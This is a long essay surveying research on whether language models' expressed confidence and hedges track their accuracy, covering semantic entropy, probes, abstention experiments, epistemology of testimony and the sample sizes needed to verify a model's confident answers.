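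A recent experiment supports this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models (three Qwen3 and one Llama) to attach a confidence score to each sentence, rewarding scores that matched the consistency of repeated samples. On a scale where 1 is perfect, average faithfulness over ten datasets rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, though the training questions came from only one of the ten. Then turning the scores into hedges barely lowered faithfulness. Much larger commercial models given only a special prompt scored between 0.61 and 0.70.

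A model's "internal state" can mean several things. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) measured confidence in the same chains of reasoning from the model's activations, its token probabilities and repeated samples. For the model QwQ-32B on a set of very hard expert questions, the averages were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, respectively. Some of that gap may come from the different scales, but the order also changed between tasks, and on legal questions repeated sampling gave the highest figure. Whether a hedge is faithful can therefore depend on which measure is used.

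The wording of hedges is a further difficulty. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found that models do not use a given hedge at a consistent level of internal confidence, even when each model can give the hedge its own meaning.

### Faithful and wrong

Yona and colleagues point out that faithfulness applies to each answer, whereas calibration is a property of a whole set. When a faithful model sounds sure, it would probably give the same answer if someone asked again. A reader can use that information, but she usually wants to know whether the answer is true.

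After training, the small Llama model's stated confidence faithfully matched its internal confidence, but its internal confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were right. The model answered only 41% of questions correctly, and its internal confidence had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.24 it would have scored by giving every answer a 41% chance. Qwen3-8B's internal confidence was more useful, with a score of 0.19 and 57% of answers right. Both models were about equally faithful, so the difference came from how well their internal confidence predicted whether their answers were right.

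Errors made with high internal confidence are the worst case, because a model that hedges faithfully states them without a hedge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can make such errors even on questions where they have the right answer. A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), found that 9% to 43% of hallucinations on facts the model had came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. Many right answers came with low certainty, so a rule of staying silent when uncertain would have suppressed them, as Yona and colleagues fear.

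They call confident errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. But the models in *HACK* already had the knowledge, so more of it can't be the whole remedy for their errors. And a reader who believes only confident answers has no protection from such errors, however faithful the model is.

### The reader's share of the work

If hedges match internal confidence exactly, they rank the answers in the same order and have the same AUROC. So if a model's internal signal has an AUROC of 0.71, a reader who believes only its confident answers faces the same curve as in the simulation, except that she, rather than the model, discards correct answers to avoid wrong ones. But she can also see the doubtful answers, set her own threshold and check any answer that matters. A doubtful screenwriter's name can be very useful to someone who can look it up in a minute, and much less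 useful to someone who has to act on it unchecked.

Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that a person who makes a plain statement signals that they know it, and that a hedge withdraws this signal. The listener then has warrant only for a weaker attitude, such as a moderate credence, and the speaker takes on less responsibility. A speaker who hedges strategically, for instance to avoid blame, deprives listeners of the warrant for a stronger belief. If this carries over to language models, it supports the demand for faithful hedges, because a model that hedged everything to protect its developer would leave readers without warrant to believe even its best answers outright.

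The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. On this ranking, a hedged answer is better than silence only when it is right.

An example with invented values shows when a hedged answer is better than silence. Let silence be worth 0, a confident answer 1 if right and −4 if wrong, and a hedged answer 0.6 if right and −0.6 if wrong. If the model cannot hedge, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. If it can, it should answer confidently above about 89%, hedge between 50% and 89%, and stay silent below 50%. This advantage depends entirely on how readers interpret hedges. If they ignore them, a hedged error does as much harm as a confident one, and the threshold for answering returns to 80%.

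OpenAI's Model Spec includes a case where silence is clearly better than a hedged answer. A user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". The hash is a string of 32 characters that a program can compute exactly, so a guess would almost certainly be wrong and of no use to the reader. The Model Spec recommends that a model unsure of the hash suggest a suitable tool, and it counts a wrong hash as a violation even if the model prefaces it with "I believe". The proposal by Yona and colleagues needs a level of confidence below which a model should stop guessing, but they do not give one.

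Yona and colleagues compare a good model to a doctor, whom patients trust because she distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis she is still testing. But a doctor with a hypothesis usually orders the test herself, while a chatbot that hedges leaves the checking to the reader. The comparison fits better when the model has tools. Yona and colleagues want the model's internal confidence to guide its tool use as well, so that it searches when its confidence is low and weighs what it finds against what it has already learned.

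### Objections that Yona and colleagues consider

One objection is that users prefer decisive answers and may take constant hedging for incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal does not cover creative work, and that in a long answer the model can mark only the doubtful date or line of code. This reduces clutter, but it doesn't address users who ask a plain factual question and prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged one. If developers train models on such preferences, they will reward the behaviour that Yona and colleagues want to remove.

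Others worry that work on hedging will take effort away from making models more knowledgeable. Yona and colleagues answer that developers already have strong reasons to add knowledge, and that faithful uncertainty is for the questions that remain beyond a model's knowledge. They present the two as complements, and a model with both would be better than a model with either alone.

The deepest objection is that models may already contain a signal of truth that current probes are too crude to detect. Yona and colleagues think it is worth searching for one, but they doubt that a single representation of truth covers the whole range of obscure facts. Confidence signals, by contrast, are available now. Yona and colleagues add that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have become better at expressing confidence even while hallucinating more. This suggests to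 them that expressing confidence and avoiding hallucination are separate abilities.

Their case for hedging over silence is therefore only as strong as their conjecture. If better probes raised the AUROC to 0.95, a model could cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining, while withholding fewer than one in twenty of its right answers. There would then be much less reason to give readers the doubtful answers.

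## The objection that a model cannot vouch for itself

Selective trust and hedging both depend on a model's report about itself. But it seems odd for someone who doubts a model's answers to be reassured by the same model's report of high confidence. Critics have traced the problem to shared faults, circular reasoning, indifference to truth, and a confusion between testimony and measurement. The best reply to most of these worries is a record of confident answers that someone has checked independently of the model.

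### Shared faults

The same network produces a model's answer and its confidence report. If the model learned a false date from a popular website, it may also report high confidence in that date, so asking how sure it is would not be an independent check.

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested eight ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 models that answer questions about medical images. The estimates were worst where the models were least accurate, which is where a clinician most needs them. When the researchers hid the correct option in multiple-choice questions, accuracy collapsed but the models' uncertainty barely changed.

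How far the faults overlap depends on where the confidence comes from. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) contrasts first-order and second-order systems. In a first-order system, the signal that selects the answer also sets the confidence. If such a system always gives its most probable answer, it has no basis for judging that answer wrong. In a second-order system, a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer. The paper compares this to the way a person may fail to recall a name but still recognize that a suggested name is wrong.

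To find out which description fits, they had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. The model got 75.5% of the questions right. It approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, the probabilities of the words in the answer did not predict which ones the model would reject (an AUROC of 0.48, about chance), but its stated confidence did (0.74). Stated confidence therefore reflects more than the process that picks the answer.

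These figures mean that out of every 100 answers, Gemma approved about 91, of which 74 were right, and rejected about nine, of which nearly eight were wrong. A rejection is therefore quite informative, but keeping only the approved answers raises accuracy just from 75.5% to about 82%. Gemma also detected wrong answers planted by the researchers, even plausible ones, more easily than its own. A fault partly shared between answering and checking would produce this pattern.

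Researchers also dispute whether a model has special insight into its own accuracy. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether their own answers and each other's were right, and reported that Qwen predicted Llama's accuracy better than Llama did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanation of its own answer helps predict its behaviour better than an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer. The two findings are compatible because a model could have special information about what it will do without having any about whether it is right.

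A confidence report can be useful even though it comes from the same model as the answer. An eyewitness's identification and her confidence in it come from the same memory, yet her initial confidence is a useful guide to whether she is right. The report's value depends on how much information it adds. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) makes the related point that when agents correct their own work, their self-assessments are fallible and have no automatic authority over the conclusions they assess. Even a good overall record does not show that a self-assessment is reliable when it conflicts with the conclusion, because those cases are not a random selection. For Gemma, those cases are the nine answers in 100 that it rejected, and about 84% of its rejections were right. Withholding those nine would remove nearly eight errors and one or two right answers.

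The same flaw can make a model both wrong and confident, but people can estimate how often this happens by checking a sample of its confident answers. The objection is a good reason not to trust a model's confidence before that check, but a much weaker one afterwards.

### Bootstrapping

*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) examines at length a well-known case of circular reasoning that the philosopher Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it reliable and no other way to find out how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full". She believes that the tank is full and infers that the gauge was right. She does the same for nine more days, counts ten correct readings out of ten, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

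A gauge that showed one of five possible readings at random would be right ten times in a row about once in ten million tries, so a real record of ten correct readings would be excellent evidence that the gauge works. Roxanne's record is worthless because she never checked the tank.

Vogel used the case against reliabilism, which seems to approve each of Roxanne's steps. The case is also a problem for the argument for selective trust, because that argument does not require a believer to have evidence that her source is reliable. Someone who believes a chatbot's confident answers, counts each one as a success and concludes that its confident answers are reliable has done what Roxanne did. Using the model to grade its own answers is not much better. On a test where Gemma scored 75.5%, its own grading would have produced a score of 91%.

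Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same trouble faces any theory on which a source can provide knowledge before a person knows that the source is reliable. Requiring knowledge of reliability first would avoid the trouble, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* warns that this could lead to radical scepticism. If the requirement covers eyesight, memory and reasoning, it is hard to see how anyone could start learning whether they are reliable. Chatbots are easier to check, because people can compare their answers with books, instruments and what other people say. A person can therefore demand evidence of reliability from a chatbot without demanding it from every source.

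Barnett accepts the demand for prior evidence about sources of testimony. On his view, it is wrong to rely on a questionable source's word about its own reliability simply because it is wrong to rely on its word about anything. He also thinks that ignoring such a source would be a mistake. The right credence in what it reports is its expected reliability, an average over the possible levels of reliability, weighted by how likely each one is. If a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing on yes-or-no questions, that comes to

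½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%

Checking answers changes this figure, but merely hearing more of them does not. If the person checks five answers and all are right, the probability that the source is perfect rises from 50% to about 97%, because a guesser would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. The source's expected reliability rises to about 98%.

Barnett's other example is closer to a chatbot that vouches for itself. Raymond is on an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" The stranger says yes, as both knights and knaves would. If all three types were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the stranger is a knight rises from 33% to 40%, and so does the chance that he is a knave. The stranger's expected reliability stays at 50%, so Raymond has no more reason than before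 to believe the stranger's next answer.

A chatbot's general assurance that it is reliable is no more useful than the stranger's "yes". Confidence that varies from answer to answer is different, because an outsider can count how often the confident answers are right. That count shows what the model's confidence means, so a user can treat the confidence as evidence without trusting the model's claims about its own reliability.

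A user can still go wrong by giving a model's confidence too much weight. Barnett describes Charles, who knows that his barometer is reliable but not whether it is perfect. Charles treats every reading as certain, so he counts each one as correct, and after 100 days he concludes from this record that the barometer is perfect. A user who knows that a model's confident answers are right 95% of the time, but treats each one as certain, could similarly conclude that they are always right.

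### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense, because the system produces convincing text without regard to whether it is true. If they are right, the charge should also apply to what a model says about its own confidence, such as "I'm 95% sure."

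Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, thinks this view is broadly right about models that only predict the next word. But she doubts that a machine without a mind can be indifferent, or can say things in the full sense. She therefore proposes a definition that doesn't mention attitudes, under which a model bullshits when it responds to a factual question with a claim whose truth it has not assessed.

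In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, though she had no reason to think he ever had. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 where Major misstepped at the water's edge and ended up soaked but smiling. A month later, its answer to the same question was that no such incident was on record, although other users could still get the false story. Fisher concludes that models can bullshit but don't have to. A developer could have a system check each answer against outside sources before the user sees it, then remove doubtful answers or flag them with a "maybe".

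On Fisher's definition, such a system would no longer be bullshitting even if its sources were poor and its answers often false, because the definition requires only some attempt at checking. So a system can pass her test and still be unreliable. Nor does something need to be concerned with truth to be reliable. A fuel gauge has no such concern, but a driver with evidence that it works can rely on it.

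That comparison is the main reply to the objection. Indifference removes one reason for believing a person, that she is trying to get things right, but leaves other reasons in place. A float in the tank connects a gauge's reading to the fuel level. Training might create a similar connection between a language model's confidence and its accuracy, for instance by rewarding the model for a good Brier score. Finding out whether training has done so for a particular model requires checking its record, because an argument about how models work in general can't settle the question.

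Researchers can also measure one kind of indifference. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) defines a "Bullshit Index" as

1 − |correlation between the model's internal belief and its explicit claim|

where the claim is "true" or "false" and the belief is a probability. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its internal probabilities scores 1. A model that always states what its probabilities favour scores close to 0, and so does one that always states the opposite, which fits Frankfurt's view that a liar keeps track of the truth. As with faithful uncertainty, a good score doesn't show that the model's confident answers are right.

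### Testimony or measurement

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that calibration is the wrong test for a model's stated confidence. Calibration suits signals that resemble measurements, such as the probabilities a network assigns to its possible outputs. The paper considers it a category error to apply calibration to a sentence such as "I'm 95% sure", because the sentence is testimony. A model describing an image is like a witness whose authority depends on what they could see.

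The paper proposes three norms for judging such a witness. Its confidence should respond to defeaters (evidence that undermines the claim) and fit the reasons it gives. Its reports about the image should also cohere with its reading of the text.

The paper illustrates this with a small probe of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items. The tests added noise to the image, covered part of it, challenged the answer in writing, or pressed the model without giving a reason. The model gave specific reasons based on what was visible. But when the image was mildly degraded, its stated confidence stayed close to the maximum even as the evidence it cited grew weaker.

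A test of one model on thirty items is limited evidence, but larger tests had similar results. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested three vision-language models on corrupted images. The models were overconfident in most experiments, and more severe corruption made them worse at estimating their uncertainty. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added an "unknown" option to yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contained. Most models rarely chose it, even when the image showed almost nothing.

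Text can expose the same weakness. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested two older OpenAI models on questions accompanied by explanations in which false statements had replaced the correct ones. On school mathematics problems without any explanation, GPT-3.5 was right 8% of the time and its stated confidence averaged 74%. With the misleading explanations, its accuracy fell to 2% and its confidence rose to 93%. GPT-4o did slightly better, with confidence falling from 92% to 88% as accuracy fell from 24% to 17%. Higher confidence is somewhat understandable if a model takes the explanation at face value, but a user who pastes a flawed argument into a chatbot needs it to become less confident.

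These failures are real, but they don't show that calibration is the wrong test. Dawid's weather forecasters and eyewitnesses both give testimony, and researchers have learned a great deal about both by comparing their confidence with their accuracy. The measurement-like signals are also less straightforward than the contrast with testimony suggests. Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Asking Is Not Enough* that comparisons between stated confidence and token probabilities depend on choices that researchers rarely make explicit, such as which version of the answer they take the probability of.

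Dawid's stricter test, which checks calibration on subsets of the answers, would also detect much of what the ICML paper describes. If a model stays 95% confident while its accuracy drops as images get worse, it will fail that test on the worst images.

The proposed norms are most useful when a person has no answer key. She can't check calibration on a single answer, but she can crop the photograph, point out a contrary detail or insist that the model is wrong. A model that follows the norms should become less confident if the crop or the detail weakens the evidence, but not merely because she insists. Passing this test is encouraging, but confidence can move in the right direction and still be far too high, so the test doesn't replace a record of the model's past accuracy.

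### What a track record takes

Suppose a tester wants to show that a model's confident answers are wrong less than 5% of the time. She fixes what counts as confident, draws confident answers at random, and checks them without relying on the model. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in n answers would be 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59:

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

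So after 59 checked answers with no errors, she can conclude at the 95% level that the error rate is below 5%. This means a model with an error rate of 5% or more would pass her test less than one time in 20. It does not mean this model has a 95% probability of having an error rate below 5%, since that probability also depends on how plausible such a rate was before the test.

Stricter standards need many more answers, and so does allowing for an error:

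| Error rate to rule out | Answers needed with no errors | Answers needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The tester must choose the sample size in advance. If she starts with 59, finds an error and carries on to 93, she has given the model two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds. She also has to account for every model she tests. Among 20 models that are each wrong on 5% of their confident answers, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gives 59 confident answers without an error.

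A model that is wrong on only 1% of its confident answers still has about a 45% chance of making an error in 59 of them and failing the test, so a tester who expects a few errors should plan a larger sample. She will also need to ask more questions than the number of confident answers she wants. Source B is confident on 40% of questions, so it would take about 148 questions to collect 59 confident answers.

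The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Fifty-nine questions about the same drug might be equivalent to only a handful of separate tests, because one false belief about the drug could make many answers wrong or none. The calculation also assumes that the checker is accurate. If the tester checks the answers with another language model trained on much the same text, both models may make the same mistake, and the check would miss it. The result applies only to the same model, prompted the same way, on the kind of questions the tester sampled.

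### Whether each user needs the evidence

Most chatbot users will never check 59 answers. An older dispute about testimony includes the question of whether they need some evidence of reliability before they believe an answer.

Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. DuVall's example is Elizabeth Fricker, who wrote in 1994 that a hearer should always assess a speaker's trustworthiness, and that presuming it is "gullibility". A trustworthy speaker is sincere and competent on the matter in question. The hearer judges this by asking what best explains the speaker's statement. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, she may be joking, mistaken or right, and the hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is right.

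Anti-reductionists defend trust as the default. Tyler Burge holds that a person is entitled to accept what others present to her as true, if she understands it and has no stronger reasons not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes C. A. J. Coady's point that few people have checked the geography of the world for themselves, or made the observations that show the stars to be immensely distant. If people had to verify their sources before believing them, they would know very little.

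A user may never have seen a model's track record, even though the model has passed a careful public test of its confident answers. On Fricker's view, she isn't yet justified in believing a confident answer, because a test she hasn't heard of gives her no reason to believe it. Once she reads about the test, she has evidence of the model's competence. (Sincerity is harder to apply to a model, and the nearest equivalent may be faithful uncertainty.) She is now relying on the testers' word, so she has to assess them too, but this is usually easier because she can find out who paid for the test and whether anyone has repeated it.

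She could believe the answer at once on Burge's and Coady's view, provided that default trust extends to machines and she has no reason for doubt. Both conditions are doubtful. DuVall rejects automatic trust in language models and allows only that they can qualify as credible experts in limited circumstances. And anyone who knows that chatbots often make things up has a reason to doubt what they say. To set that doubt aside for the confident answers, she needs a reason to think they are more reliable than the rest, and the public test would give her one.

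Both views make the test important for a user who knows that chatbots make mistakes. They differ about a user who has never heard of such mistakes, since only the anti-reductionist can say that her trust is justified without evidence. Burge and Coady would let a user accept the testers' published result unless something seemed wrong with it, while Fricker would want her to consider whether the testers are competent and honest. Neither view requires her to repeat the test.

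## What a model's internal signals reveal about its errors

A chatbot user normally sees one answer and any confidence the model states. A developer can also use the model's internal confidence signals to mark some answers as confident. These signals work well for detecting errors that vary between attempts, but much less well for errors the model repeats every time.

### The probability of the answer

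A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The simplest confidence signal combines the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.68. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.88 in this example.

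Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested the answer probabilities of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size. The letters mattered because in free text, different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split the probability between them, so a low probability may reflect only a choice of words.

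Training a model to be a helpful assistant worsens this calibration. The Anthropic models looked badly miscalibrated after such training, but dividing the raw scores behind the probabilities by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. This adjustment, called temperature scaling, makes every probability less extreme. It works for the same reason a reader can correct the overconfident copy of source B.

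Kadavath and colleagues also had models check their own answers. The model reads the question and its proposed answer, then chooses between "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True", called P(True), is the confidence score. Without examples in the prompt, the scores mostly stayed near 50%. They became more useful when the prompt included worked examples and several of the model's other attempts at the same question. With these additions, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers overall.

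### Agreement among repeated samples

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A model that keeps changing its answer is probably guessing. But it may also be giving the same answer in different words, and a useful measure has to tell these cases apart. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this in three steps:

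1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model checks each pair, and two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
3. Compute the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups.

If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

(The full method weights each answer by its probability. Simply counting answers, as here, works about as well and needs no access to the probabilities.)

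One of their examples is the cancer drug sotorasib, which targets a protein called KRAS G12C. A model sometimes gives that answer and sometimes G12D. Suppose it says G12C seven times out of ten and G12D three times. The entropy is

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

The score for ten answers ranges from 0, if they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30, if they all have different meanings. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which score ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three answers. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" score 0 because they have the same meaning, though a method that compared exact wording would treat them as three answers.

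Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wording, 0.70 for P(True), and 0.69 for a small classifier trained on the models' activations. They also applied it to GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. They split the text into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether GPT-4 gave the same answers again.

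Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. A model asked when a television service launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups, so it flagged a right answer as doubtful.

Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning the model could have answered differently if sampled again. They warn that their method does not help when a model has learned a common misconception.

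### Trained heads and probes

Another approach is to train a predictor on the model's own record. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer trivia questions 30 times each and noted how often it was right. They added an extra output to the model, called a head, and trained it to predict this success rate from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the head separated the ones the model usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86.

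The head's estimates also changed with information in the prompt. The head estimated an 18% chance that the model would correctly name the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the head's training had included no such articles.

A head like this might learn only which questions are hard for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Each model's head scored the questions its own model got right only 5 to 7 points higher than those the other model got right. So the head had learned something specific to its model, but much of its success may have come from recognizing hard questions.

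A probe is an alternative that takes less compute, because it leaves the model unchanged. Heads and probes both need training on questions with known answers, whereas semantic entropy does not.

### Whether models act on their confidence

A confidence signal that researchers extract from a model might not affect what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence affects behavior in four phases, using 1,000 four-choice questions on obscure facts.

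In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. In the second, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time, more often where its earlier confidence had been low. An extra 10 points of confidence reduced its chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and at 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its subject and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text.

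The third phase was an intervention on Gemma 3 27B, the model from the trivia experiment in the previous section. The researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They computed the difference between the two groups' average activations, then added it to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions. Without intervention, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7%.

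Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence leads to a decision. The effect itself is strong evidence that this activation pattern controls abstention. The 67% is harder to interpret because the supposed cause overlaps with the effect. The confidence measure includes the probability of the abstention option, and Gemma abstains when that option is the most probable.

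In the last phase, the prompt specified how confident the models had to be to answer, with thresholds from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but GPT-4o did not follow the numbers literally. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even when instructed to answer if it was more than 46% sure. DeepSeek and Qwen models also abstained more when their confidence was low. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

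Abstaining based on confidence improved accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o got 64% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them, and 69% of those it chose to answer when it could abstain. For every 100 questions, abstaining avoided about 23 errors but lost about 34 right answers. Gemma gained even less. The intervention raised the share of questions it answered from a third to 93%, and its accuracy fell only from 59% to 54%.

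This is because confidence was a weak guide to correctness on these questions. A probe on Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59. Once Kumaran and colleagues accounted for the model's confidence, nothing else the probe had learned about correctness helped predict abstention. The models abstained based on their confidence, and there was no sign that they had more accurate information about whether their answers would be right.

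### When a familiar name overrides doubt

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces one way in which Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer. The paper follows the model's features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for "can't answer" are active by default when someone asks a question. If the question contains a familiar name, features for known names suppress them, and the model answers.

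The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially switched on the known-name features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention, because a model can recognize a name without having the relevant fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default, but the model apparently could not retrieve the title of a paper he wrote, so it produced a plausible one.

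The evidence comes from one model and a small number of prompts. If the mechanism is general, confident errors should be most common on questions about people and things that are somewhat familiar to the model. An unknown name would leave the default in place, and the model would usually have learned the facts about a very famous one. Consistent with this, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The Alignment Paradox* that confident errors in five families of open models were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 monthly Wikipedia views.

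### How well the signals separate right from wrong

Yona and colleagues give an AUROC range of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions, based on several kinds of signal. The range includes the 0.79 average for semantic entropy. In other studies they review, AUROC was at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies.

Some newer results are lower, which makes removing errors by abstention costlier still. On the obscure facts in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.63 for Gemma, 0.68 for DeepSeek, 0.70 for Qwen and 0.75 for GPT-4o. (The paper also gives much higher figures, 0.81 for Gemma and 0.90 for GPT-4o, on a separate set of questions that served to set the temperature. The lower ones come from the questions in the experiment itself.)

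*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (October 2026) tests newer models on a related task, judging whether a text contains a hallucination. The average AUROC of the specialized judges' confidence was 0.64 for the hardest type of hallucination and 0.70 for the next hardest. Most of these judges made between 10% and 30% of their errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more. Two GPT-6 models also tested were clearly more overconfident. These figures are not directly comparable with those for answers to questions, but they provide no evidence that newer models have moved beyond the earlier range.

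### How often models are sure and wrong

Huang and colleagues counted near-certain errors before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They asked the models roughly 22,000 factual questions and called an answer near-certain if the average probability of its tokens was at least 0.95. After this training, near-certain errors were 10 to 35 times as common. In Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768.

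Near-certain right answers became more common too. The counts give the coverage and selective accuracy for a reader who accepts only near-certain answers:

| Model | Coverage before | Selective accuracy before | Coverage after | Selective accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 96% | 25% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 97% | 31% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 97% | 25% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 8% | 97% | 24% | 89% |
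| Qwen3-14B | 13% | 96% | 40% | 77% |

A reader who learned to trust near-certain answers from the raw models would be wrong far more often with the assistants. Part of the increase comes from overconfidence, which a higher threshold might correct. The prompt format also contributes. When Huang and colleagues gave three of the assistants plain text to complete, near-certain errors were 4 to 14 times as common as in the raw models, compared with 10 to 35 times in the chat format.

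However, many of these errors are stable. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a near-certain error, the assistants repeated the false answer in 68% of cases. Remedies such as cautious prompts, self-correction and repeated sampling removed at most about 8% of the near-certain errors while keeping nearly all the right answers. The researchers also changed the training to limit how far it can widen the gap between the preferred answer and the alternatives. This removed up to 35% of the near-certain errors compared with standard training.

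Other studies count an answer as confident if repeated samples all agree. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) drew eight samples for each of a set of financial questions. Qwen3-8B was unanimous on 82% of questions and unanimously wrong on 19%, so about 77% of its unanimous answers were right, not much better than the 70% for all its answers. Llama-3.1-8B was unanimous on only 36% and unanimously wrong on 5%, so about 86% of its unanimous answers were right, compared with 60% of all its answers. Agreement was therefore a much better sign of a correct answer for Llama-3.1-8B, even though it was less accurate overall.

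On very hard questions, agreement among a model's answers can be weak evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares several people's runs of GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In 28% of cases, the model was unanimously wrong for everyone who ran it, and in 50% it was unanimously wrong for at least one person. A few of the questions seem to have faulty answer keys, which would inflate these figures slightly.

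### Two reasons for repeating an error

A model may repeat an error because it has learned something false, or because the prompt causes it to miss a question it can otherwise answer correctly. Simhi and colleagues studied only the second kind of error. They chose questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then placed harmless text before them, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model then answered some of the questions wrong, and in between 10% and 40% of these new errors, its certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

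Recent commercial models can answer a question incorrectly even when they get the underlying facts right. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tests models on questions that depend on two facts and also asks about each fact separately. When a model got both facts right, it still got the main question wrong 2% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8% for GPT-5.2, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 34% for DeepSeek V3.2.

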